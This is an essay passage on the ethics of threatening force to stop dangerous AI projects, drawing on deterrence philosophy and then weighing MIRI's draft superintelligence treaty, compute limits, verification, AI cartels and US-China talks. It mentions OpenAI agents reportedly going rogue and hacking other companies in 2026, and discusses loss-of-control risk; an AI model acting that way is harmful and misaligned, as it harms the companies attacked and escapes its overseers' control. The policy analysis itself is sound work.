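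Most philosophers think coercion needs a justification, but they disagree about why. Mitchell Berman argues that a threat is wrong when the threatened act would be wrong. This explains what is wrong with an armed robber's threat, but not with the threats of some blackmailers, who have a right to reveal what they threaten to reveal. Stephen White argues that a coercer makes the target responsible for whether the coercer does harm, often a responsibility the target shouldn't have to bear. Yudkowsky assigned responsibility this way when he blamed the owner of a rogue data centre for any nuclear war that followed an attack on it. On White's account, this is fair only if the attackers were entitled to make their demand. Otherwise the owner could blame the attackers for the war, having warned them that an attack would lead to one.

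### Kavka's paradox

Nuclear deterrence is the usual counterexample to the idea that a threat is only as good as the act threatened. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes what he calls a special deterrent situation, which has four features:

- A defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by really intending to harm innocent people if it happens.
- The intention would very likely work.
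- The threatened harm is about as great as the harm of the offence, or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 10 per cent chance of suffering a nuclear attack that would kill 100 million people. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but retaliation would kill another 100 million. Expected deaths are 10 million without the intention and 2 million with it, so forming the intention looks right. Yet once an attack has happened, retaliating would kill 100 million people and save nobody.

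This conflicts with what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. A man who plans a murder but is thwarted by his victim's heart attack is about as bad as a murderer, and so is a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, even if no insult comes. Kavka thinks the principle fails for deterrence because an intention normally matters only through the act it leads to, while a deterrent intention has effects of its own. If it works, it prevents the circumstances in which the defender would have to act on it.

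A rational and good person can't just decide to intend to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to do it. She would first have to make herself worse, for example through re-education that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, and wrong for a partly corrupt government to reform if that meant losing its will to retaliate. A good person could instead avoid corrupting herself by handing the decision to someone vengeful or to a machine.

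Even someone who accepts all this can object to a particular threat. The essay *Devils Bargains* points out that forming the intention may still be wrong because it is too risky, unlikely to succeed or damaging to relations between the two sides, or because there are better ways to dissuade the opponent. These are serious possibilities with AI, where governments have barely tried the alternatives.

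### Gauthier changes his mind

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox in 1984 by arguing that retaliation can be rational. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier held that if forming an intention best serves a person's interests, then both the intention and acting on it are rational. In his view, someone who makes such a threat has already weighed and accepted the risk of having to carry it out, so they have no good reason to back out if the threat fails to deter.

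Ten years later, Gauthier withdrew this defence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which compares threats with assurances. Suppose a farmer sincerely promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. If the neighbour does, keeping the promise takes effort, but the farmer is still better off than if he had never made it. Now suppose he threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair unless the neighbour helps to maintain it, and the neighbour refuses. If the farmer carries out the threat, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it. He also knows by then that making the threat was a mistake, and carrying it out would make the consequences worse for him.

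Gauthier does allow for a general policy of making threats and carrying out the ones that fail. If nine threats each gain a state 10 and a tenth fails, the state can lose 30 by carrying out the tenth and still be 60 better off than with no policy. But no policy could gain enough to make up for carrying out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring "utter disaster" on the threatener. A rational agent who understood this couldn't sincerely make such a threat, even if it would have worked.

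By this reasoning, a government could rationally keep a policy of sabotaging AI projects that cross a red line, even if some of the sabotage turned out to be pointless, but it couldn't rationally carry out a threat to start a nuclear war that would destroy its own country. Gauthier's conclusions are only about rationality, and a policy that benefits the state following it can still be unjust to everyone else.

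### Intending to kill the innocent

The lawyer John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez reject nuclear deterrence altogether in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). Grisez had argued in a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, that choosing to kill innocent people is always wrong, and that it is no better to choose to kill them under conditions that somebody else controls. On his view, a robber who is prepared to shoot if necessary already has a murderer's will, even if he hopes that showing the gun will be enough.

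Grisez would object to a deterrent even if its missiles were aimed only at military targets. In his view, if the threat works because millions of civilians would die, their deaths are part of what the government has chosen. He expected the Soviet Union to reduce a disarmed America to a puppet and thought that would be a frightful evil, but he still wanted the United States to dismantle its deterrent.

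McMahan's "Deterrence and Deontology" (1985), published two years before Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's book, criticises the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it involves intending to kill the innocent, although McMahan also opposed deterrence. He asks whether the ban on this intention is absolute. If it isn't, good enough consequences can outweigh it, and a supporter of deterrence will say that preventing nuclear war is good enough. If it is absolute, then keeping the peace for decades by deterrence is as wrong as firing the missiles, which is very hard to believe. McMahan notes that even the American Catholic bishops, who condemned the intention, didn't call for unilateral nuclear disarmament. Grisez did call for it, so this point doesn't count against him.

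McMahan's best example compares two imaginary countries. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The leaders of Incertia have avoided deciding because they think the intention would be wrong, but they might retaliate under pressure. Enemies sense this hesitation, so they are more likely to attack Incertia. Suppose Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 4 per cent chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then twice as likely to use its weapons, yet by the argument from intention, only Sinceria's policy is wrong.

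He therefore argues that a threat is wrong because of the risk that it will be carried out. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something terrible, and wrong for citizens to support a policy that risks it in their name. How wrong depends on how large the risk is and what the alternatives are. This seems the better approach to AI too, because it takes account of the danger of a threat whether or not anyone has formally decided to carry it out.

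### Supreme emergency

Walzer thinks nuclear deterrence breaks the ordinary rules of war, but he defends it by appeal to "supreme emergency", a danger so close and so horrifying that a community may do what would otherwise be forbidden. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely and Britain had few other ways to fight. He thinks the bombing was no longer excusable once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war. He argues that nuclear weapons have made the emergency permanent.

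"We threaten evil in order not to do it," Walzer writes. McMahan calls this absurd, because a country that only wanted to avoid committing mass murder could get rid of its bombs. But Walzer can still argue that the threat is needed to stop the other side from committing mass murder.

Human extinction would be horrifying enough to count as a supreme emergency, but it is much harder to say whether it is close, because estimates of the danger differ widely. And if every large training run counted as an emergency, governments would always have an excuse to threaten mass killing. An emergency also excuses only what it requires, so a government that could stop a project by damaging one building couldn't use the emergency to justify threatening a city.

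### Does bluffing help?

A government that never meant to carry out its threat would avoid the wrongful intention. Kavka thinks bluffing is usually promising and that few real cases therefore fully fit his paradox. In the example with his four conditions, a bluff would lead to no more deaths than a sincere threat as long as it kept the chance of attack at 2 per cent or below, since nobody would retaliate if it failed.

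Governments are bad at keeping this kind of secret, however. McMahan points out that a nuclear deterrent needs a long chain of command whose officers must be ready to fire. If a president secretly decided never to give the order, those officers would still intend to kill if ordered. Voters couldn't knowingly choose a policy of bluffing either, because no candidate can campaign on one. Grisez says that a secret decision not to fire would be to the leaders' personal credit but wouldn't change the public policy, which would still be a commitment to mass killing.

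Sabotaging a data centre takes far fewer people, so a bluff would be easier to keep secret. It could still do harm, because a rival that was fooled would react as it would to a sincere threat. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is likely to be worse than a false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way.

A common compromise is to stay deliberately vague about whether one would carry out the threat. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* calls this "studied ambiguity" and raises the concern that it works only if a state prepares to act. Once the weapons and plans exist, a later government could decide to use them, or someone could use them after misreading the other side.

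### Threatening a city and threatening a data centre

A threat to destroy Chinese cities unless China stops an AI project doesn't fit even Kavka's defence of deterrence very well. If the fear is domination, killing tens of millions of people would probably do more harm than it was meant to prevent. If the fear is extinction, the threatened harm is smaller than the danger, but a government could threaten the project itself instead of the cities. Grisez would forbid the threat in either case, and Gauthier would call it irrational against a country that can retaliate in kind.

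A threat to disable a data centre is much easier to defend. Even Grisez allows people to threaten what they would be permitted to do. A father who may shoot a kidnapper to save his child may also threaten to shoot. If a strike on a particular project would be justified, threatening it first is usually better, and may even be a duty, because it gives the owner a chance to stop before anyone is hurt. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* makes an exception when a warning would defeat the purpose, as it might if the owner used the time to copy the model.

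Nuclear retaliation comes after the disaster, but carrying out a threat to damage an AI project during training might still prevent one. A government that sincerely thinks such a strike is justified doesn't need to corrupt itself to intend it.

The paradox arises again when the strike would do more harm than good but the threat might work. In the last section's example of a project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a strike saved 16 million expected lives but lost 40 million. Suppose the government threatens the strike instead. If the rival gives up the project, this saves 80 million expected lives. If the rival refuses and the government goes ahead, the net loss is 24 million. Making the threat and meaning it is better than doing nothing if the threat has more than a 23 per cent chance of success. At the 35 per cent success rate that Biddle cites for compellence, the threat would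 pass this test even though carrying it out would be a mistake.

That calculation overstates the case for the threat. It leaves out the chance that the rival will attack first or work faster, and 35 per cent is probably optimistic for a demand on a nuclear power. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* argues that compellence is also harder to justify than deterrence, because the threatening state often has to do some damage before the other side takes the threat seriously. The article also concludes that threatening war over another country's unfair trade would be wrong because the war would be, though less wrong than the war itself. If Luban is right that a danger to prosperity can't justify an attack, it can't justify threatening one either.

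A government can accept a risk of escalation without intending to kill civilians. It might plan to disable one site, do all it could to avoid a wider war, and accept that one might follow anyway. By Grisez's standard, any resulting deaths could be a side effect. But if it put its nuclear forces on alert so that fear of a nuclear war would make the rival give in, it would be using the possible deaths of civilians to coerce the rival. Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance is of this second kind, so Grisez would have to condemn it even if the chance were small. McMahan's approach would judge both policies mainly by the risk they created, which seems right, since the people in the threatened cities have little reason to care whether a government wanted them to be afraid or only knew that they would be.

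### The comparison with law enforcement

Yudkowsky compares his proposed airstrikes to policing, and every legal system relies on threats. A law against theft takes away people's freedom to steal but protects their property. A worldwide ban on superintelligence might work similarly, since each country would give up the right to build it and gain protection from other countries' attempts. A member that cheated would benefit from the others' restraint while showing none itself. By Wertheimer's test, a threat to shut down its secret project might not be coercive, because the member would have no right to the project.

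*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* contrasts a playground bully, who threatens others because he is big enough to, with a headmaster who threatens to punish the bully and whose authority doesn't come from his strength. A demand by one government lacks that kind of authority. Having allies can make a threat look more legitimate, but the article points out that the Axis powers were an alliance too.

Even a treaty would give its enforcers only part of a headmaster's authority. The states enforcing a ban on AI would probably also decide who had broken it, whereas police bring suspects before a court. Consent obtained by force wouldn't add much to that authority. The 1969 Vienna Convention on treaties provides for voiding agreements signed under duress, and if the great powers made smaller countries sign by threatening to bomb them, they couldn't claim to be enforcing a rule that everyone had freely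 accepted.

The hardest case is a country that refuses to join. Immanuel Kant thought that people with no common government may force one another to set one up, because nobody's rights are secure without a judge. That gives some support to a coalition that wants to bring a country such as Russia under a ban. But Kant was describing individuals, and he allowed them to impose a shared legal order. A coalition that imposed its own rule and kept the power to interpret it would be closer to a bully than to Kant's judge. For the comparison with policing to hold, the coalition could let a body it didn't control decide whether a project was dangerous, and accept that body's rulings about the coalition's own laboratories.

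### When the threatener is in the same race

A government that threatens a rival for building superintelligence while doing the same itself can be accused of hypocrisy. This makes the threat harder to justify, though the demand could still be right, just as a smoker can be right that smoking kills. If the United States thinks that American companies are entitled to build superintelligence, it needs to explain why Chinese companies aren't. Otherwise it would be threatening China for using a right that it claims for itself.

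Hypocrisy also reduces what the threat can achieve. Suppose the American and Chinese projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, for a combined risk of 19 per cent. If the United States makes China stop and carries on alone, a 10 per cent risk remains, so the threat removes less than half the danger.

A real difference in safety could change this. If the American project had only a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the combined risk would be 11.8 per cent, and stopping the Chinese project would reduce it to 2 per cent. A one-sided demand might then be reasonable. But every government in a race is likely to think its own laboratories are the careful ones, and the people it threatens can't be expected to take its word. The American government would have to let outsiders, including Chinese experts, examine the evidence.

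That defence works only if the fear is of losing control of the AI. If the United States objects to China's project because it could let China dominate the world, a safer American system would not reassure China, since an AI that reliably obeys Washington would be a better tool of domination. The American demand would then amount to a claim that only the United States, and not China, may hold this power. People who trust the United States more than China may still prefer that result, but China has no duty to share their preference about who should win.

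The charge only partly applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because each side accepts that the other may threaten its projects on the same terms. A government would lose that defence if it threatened its rival's laboratories while protecting its own and racing ahead.

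## Can agreements or resilience replace threats of attack?

A treaty could answer the charge of hypocrisy, because it would bind the states that enforce it as well as the states they threaten. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide treaty against building superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

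### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Runs of up to 10²² operations need no permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and larger runs are illegal. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling, 10²³. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would prohibit training another model on that scale.

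The draft would require anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to move them to a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half that speed would need about four years to reach the banned amount of computation. Someone who linked a hundred hidden clusters of that size could in principle reach it in two weeks. That is a good reason for the draft to restrict research into training a model across many sites, as it does.

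The draft restricts other research too. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters and, after about four years, good home computers. MIRI thinks monitoring home computers would be wrong, so it wants to stop the research that would make this necessary. The ban would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips, but not on uses such as medical diagnosis.

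Inspectors could stop a company from training models by connecting its chips with slow cables, and they wouldn't have to read its code. This would work with the algorithms of 2025 because chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one.

Finding all the chips is harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests tracking how countries use their computing power, so that the unexplained part, or "dark compute", falls to an acceptable level. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors could account for 97 per cent of them, the other 30,000, again at half speed, could pass the treaty's limit in less than 19 hours. A run a thousand times larger than the limit would take them about two years. The low limit is therefore hard to verify, but it leaves a wide margin for error if superintelligence needs far more computing than that, though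 nobody knows whether it does.

Another problem with the draft is that the United States or China could veto a short-notice inspection of its own laboratories. Such an inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be those two countries. The draft partly makes up for this by offering asylum to whistleblowers and by having both countries check on each other with their own intelligence agencies.

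It also assumes that existing models, which companies could keep using, cannot contribute much to building superintelligence. That seemed true in August 2025 but may no longer be. Rendall and colleagues now think that AI has arguably begun to improve itself. If so, inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. MIRI warned that this kind of monitoring would get harder as models improved, and might become impossible.

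### Force with rules

The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would keep the threat of force but set rules for its use. Members could still sabotage or bomb a project that broke the ban, but except in an emergency they would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. An attacking state would have to announce its target and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

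This would improve on a strike without rules because the target would know what it must not do and how to end the attack, an assurance Schelling thought every coercive threat needs. But each state would decide for itself whether it had credible evidence of a violation. And because the Council works by consensus, it could not condemn an American attack unless the United States agreed.

A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its AI chips before it left, and accept that other states might still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

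As a less drastic alternative to a halt, Brundage proposes that governments agree on minimum standards for human oversight of AI, for security against theft, and for keeping AI from spreading the knowledge needed to make weapons of mass destruction. Countries could keep buying advanced chips as long as they met the standards. Those that broke them could lose that access, then face tariffs or embargoes and, in extreme cases, a credible threat of military action by a coalition.

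Brundage concedes that this may look much like a preemptive strike, but he says the coalition would be responding to the violation of a defined standard, while a preemptive strike happens partly because no such standard exists. This difference is important before anyone attacks, because a government that knows the standard can stay within it, and a coalition that has to point to a specific violation can't act merely because a rival is getting stronger. The difference matters much less once an attack has begun, because a nuclear power that never accepted the standard would be about as likely to retaliate as if there were none.

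### Could a treaty work without force?

Without its article on force, the treaty would depend on its members wanting to comply. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think there is a good chance the members would. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

Suppose each country gets 10 if both keep the treaty and 4 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A country then does better to keep the treaty if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. Imperfect verification can provide that much confidence.

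Now suppose one government thinks that superintelligence would be safe and hugely profitable, so that being the only one to cheat is worth 15 to it. It will cheat no matter how much it trusts the other side. An agreement without force can therefore hold between governments that all fear losing control of AI, but a government without that fear may break it. MIRI gives this as its reason for keeping force as a last resort. The threat of force might work against a small country, but against the United States or China it would be as hard to believe, and as dangerous to carry out, as the threats in earlier sections.

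Both governments would first have to be frightened enough to sign a treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* points out that the Western Allies and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together despite their hostility. This shows that bitter rivals can cooperate, but the Soviet Union joined only after Germany had invaded it, and an AI treaty would have to come before the disaster it is meant to prevent. MIRI accepts that the political will does not exist yet. It suggests working up to the treaty in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs.

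### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Brundage, doubt that governments would ever accept the necessary inspections. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. To find out what a general-purpose AI was for, they might have to examine its algorithms, its training data and how the army used it. Vaynman and Volpe think a government would rather compete than reveal all that.

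The objection is strongest against a treaty that allowed civilian AI but banned military AI. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, which forbids large training runs for any purpose, so an inspector using slow cables doesn't need to know what a model is for. The draft would still require inspectors inside sensitive sites, and MIRI lists leaked secrets among the drawbacks.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable. Members might put digital watermarks in it, run it on special chips or keep it on separate networks. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed ballistic missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos and left the space launchers above ground, so anyone could see which was which.

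Companies might join an agreement because governments are big customers and being left out is expensive. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it stood to lose $600 million a year if it was excluded from regulated markets.

A watermark identifies a military system only if its owner wants it recognised, and a secret project could leave the watermark out. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a cartel can work only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage and the first country to get AGI can't use it to eliminate its adversaries. These conditions exclude the situation where a government would be most tempted to attack. The cartel would also do nothing about a civilian laboratory losing control of its AI. Its benefits would be more modest. For example, if armies kept their AI off the computers that hospitals and banks use, an enemy would have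 less reason to bomb those computers in a war.

### Mazarr's promise not to attack

Mazarr wants the United States and China to make formal commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. This is the opposite of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and would rule out the enforcement in MIRI's draft. He also wants better intelligence about Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. The most important part of his strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is to make all of society harder to disrupt, through much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and disaster recovery plans.

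Mazarr argues that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could win by striking first. In his view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would instead make first strikes the normal way to keep order. He would rather make such strikes pointless.

His case depends on AI improving gradually. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so that no country gets a sudden and complete advantage. He admits that a single, profound threshold could change this. If AI systems doing their own research turned a small lead into an unbeatable one within months, the country that was behind would have a strong reason to break its promise. This would reverse the commitment problem, because the declining state would be the one that couldn't credibly promise not to attack.

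Mazarr thinks the greater danger is a series of serious incidents, each well short of conquest. OpenAI's rogue agents, which were hacking other companies in the summer of 2026, fit this description, and resilience is a sensible answer to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that resilience won't be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to launch than to stop. If AI leads to ten dangerous new technologies, and defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready for each, they have only a 35 per cent chance of being ready for all ten.

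Resilience is weakest against loss of control, since a superintelligence might find ways to do harm that nobody had prepared for. Mazarr's resilience measures include research on controlling AI, but he also wants the United States to keep up in the race, which leaves less time for that research to succeed.

### Surviving a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026. The strategy aims to let the United States avoid disaster however AI develops, even if a rival gets AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. To achieve this, they want the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering the military capabilities that AI might give an adversary.

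The earlier worked example shows how better defences could reduce the temptation to attack. A state's share of a prize was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. At a nuclear risk of 2 per cent, attacking was worth 3 and waiting 1.9. If better defences kept the share from falling below 0.33, waiting would be worth slightly more than 3. The state would still lose nearly half of what it had, but it would no longer gain by attacking. A country can therefore be safer without a war even if it doesn't match its rival's AI, provided it is confident that it can live with the result.

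That confidence is reasonable if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will keep protecting countries that come second. But if the first AGI brought complete dominance, those countries might have no way left to defend themselves. Rideout also does little to address the fear that superintelligence will kill everyone, because an accident in a rival's AI project could destroy even a country that can withstand the rival's lead.

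### Deterring attacks on one's own projects

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how a country could keep others from attacking its AI projects. The country could protect the projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rivals so that they have less reason to attack.

Protection includes air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity. It doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat, but the country must pay for it in advance, and the extra security slows down the AI project. Attackers can also look for whatever is still unprotected. Protection does little to deter attacks that cost almost nothing. If a cyberattack costs 1 and would gain the attacker 200, it is worth trying even with a 1 per cent chance of success.

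Threatening to punish an attacker may be cheaper, because the United States and China already have the forces to do it. But a threat to hit only the attacker's AI might not deter a country that is losing the race. That country would be giving up a weaker project to stop a stronger one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess. Threats of greater harm are harder to believe, and an attacker who expects to remain anonymous can ignore any of these threats.

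Mueller mentions that putting likely targets close to civilians, though unpleasant, would make retaliation more believable. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend keeping such targets away from civilians, and they have the better case. Putting civilians at risk to make a threat more convincing would be hard to reconcile with the legal duty to protect them from attack.

Reassurance matters because countries sometimes go to war when they can't bear the alternative, as in Mueller's example of Japan in 1941. To reassure a rival, the leading country might share some of its technology, open its projects to inspection, or even leave its data centres vulnerable so that the rival knows it could stop them. But suspicion fades slowly, and governments notice whatever confirms it. A country that promised restraint while racing as fast as it could would convince few people.

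These approaches can also conflict with each other. A well-defended data centre is less reassuring to a rival, and shared technology may help the rival to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that avoid this conflict, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks, adding spare capacity and not exaggerating what AGI will do for the armed forces. He also points out that China may not want to attack American AI, and might prefer to follow close behind, copy what works and apply it better. In that case, American laboratories would need protection from espionage more than from attack.

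### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have so far attempted much less than any of these proposals calls for. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. The previous official talks on AI were two years earlier, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

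The two governments planned to hold the first round of talks before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side and that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. According to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*, officials from both countries had already met informally at G20 events, and both governments had signed a set of principles on emerging technologies. These reports predate the September talks, so they don't cover what the talks achieved.

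Keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals is a sensible place to start, because both governments want it and neither has to slow its own laboratories. But an agreement that lets both laboratories continue at full speed would not address the fear of domination, and would do little about loss of control. China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, seemed open to a wider agenda. *China US Launch AI Dialogue* quotes him as saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Even narrow talks would give officials a channel to use in a crisis, which would be valuable under any of these strategies.

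AI companies could also agree on limits of their own, such as a level of capability that no laboratory may pass until it shows it has adequate safeguards. This would at least address loss of control, but a company that broke the agreement would face no obvious penalty, and one that never joined could ignore the limits.

The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model more powerful in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

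Outsiders would need access to a finished model to check its perplexity. Otherwise, they would have to take the developer's word for it. Inspectors can enforce MIRI's limit on training operations before a dangerous model exists. But unless governments also restrict research, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model every year.
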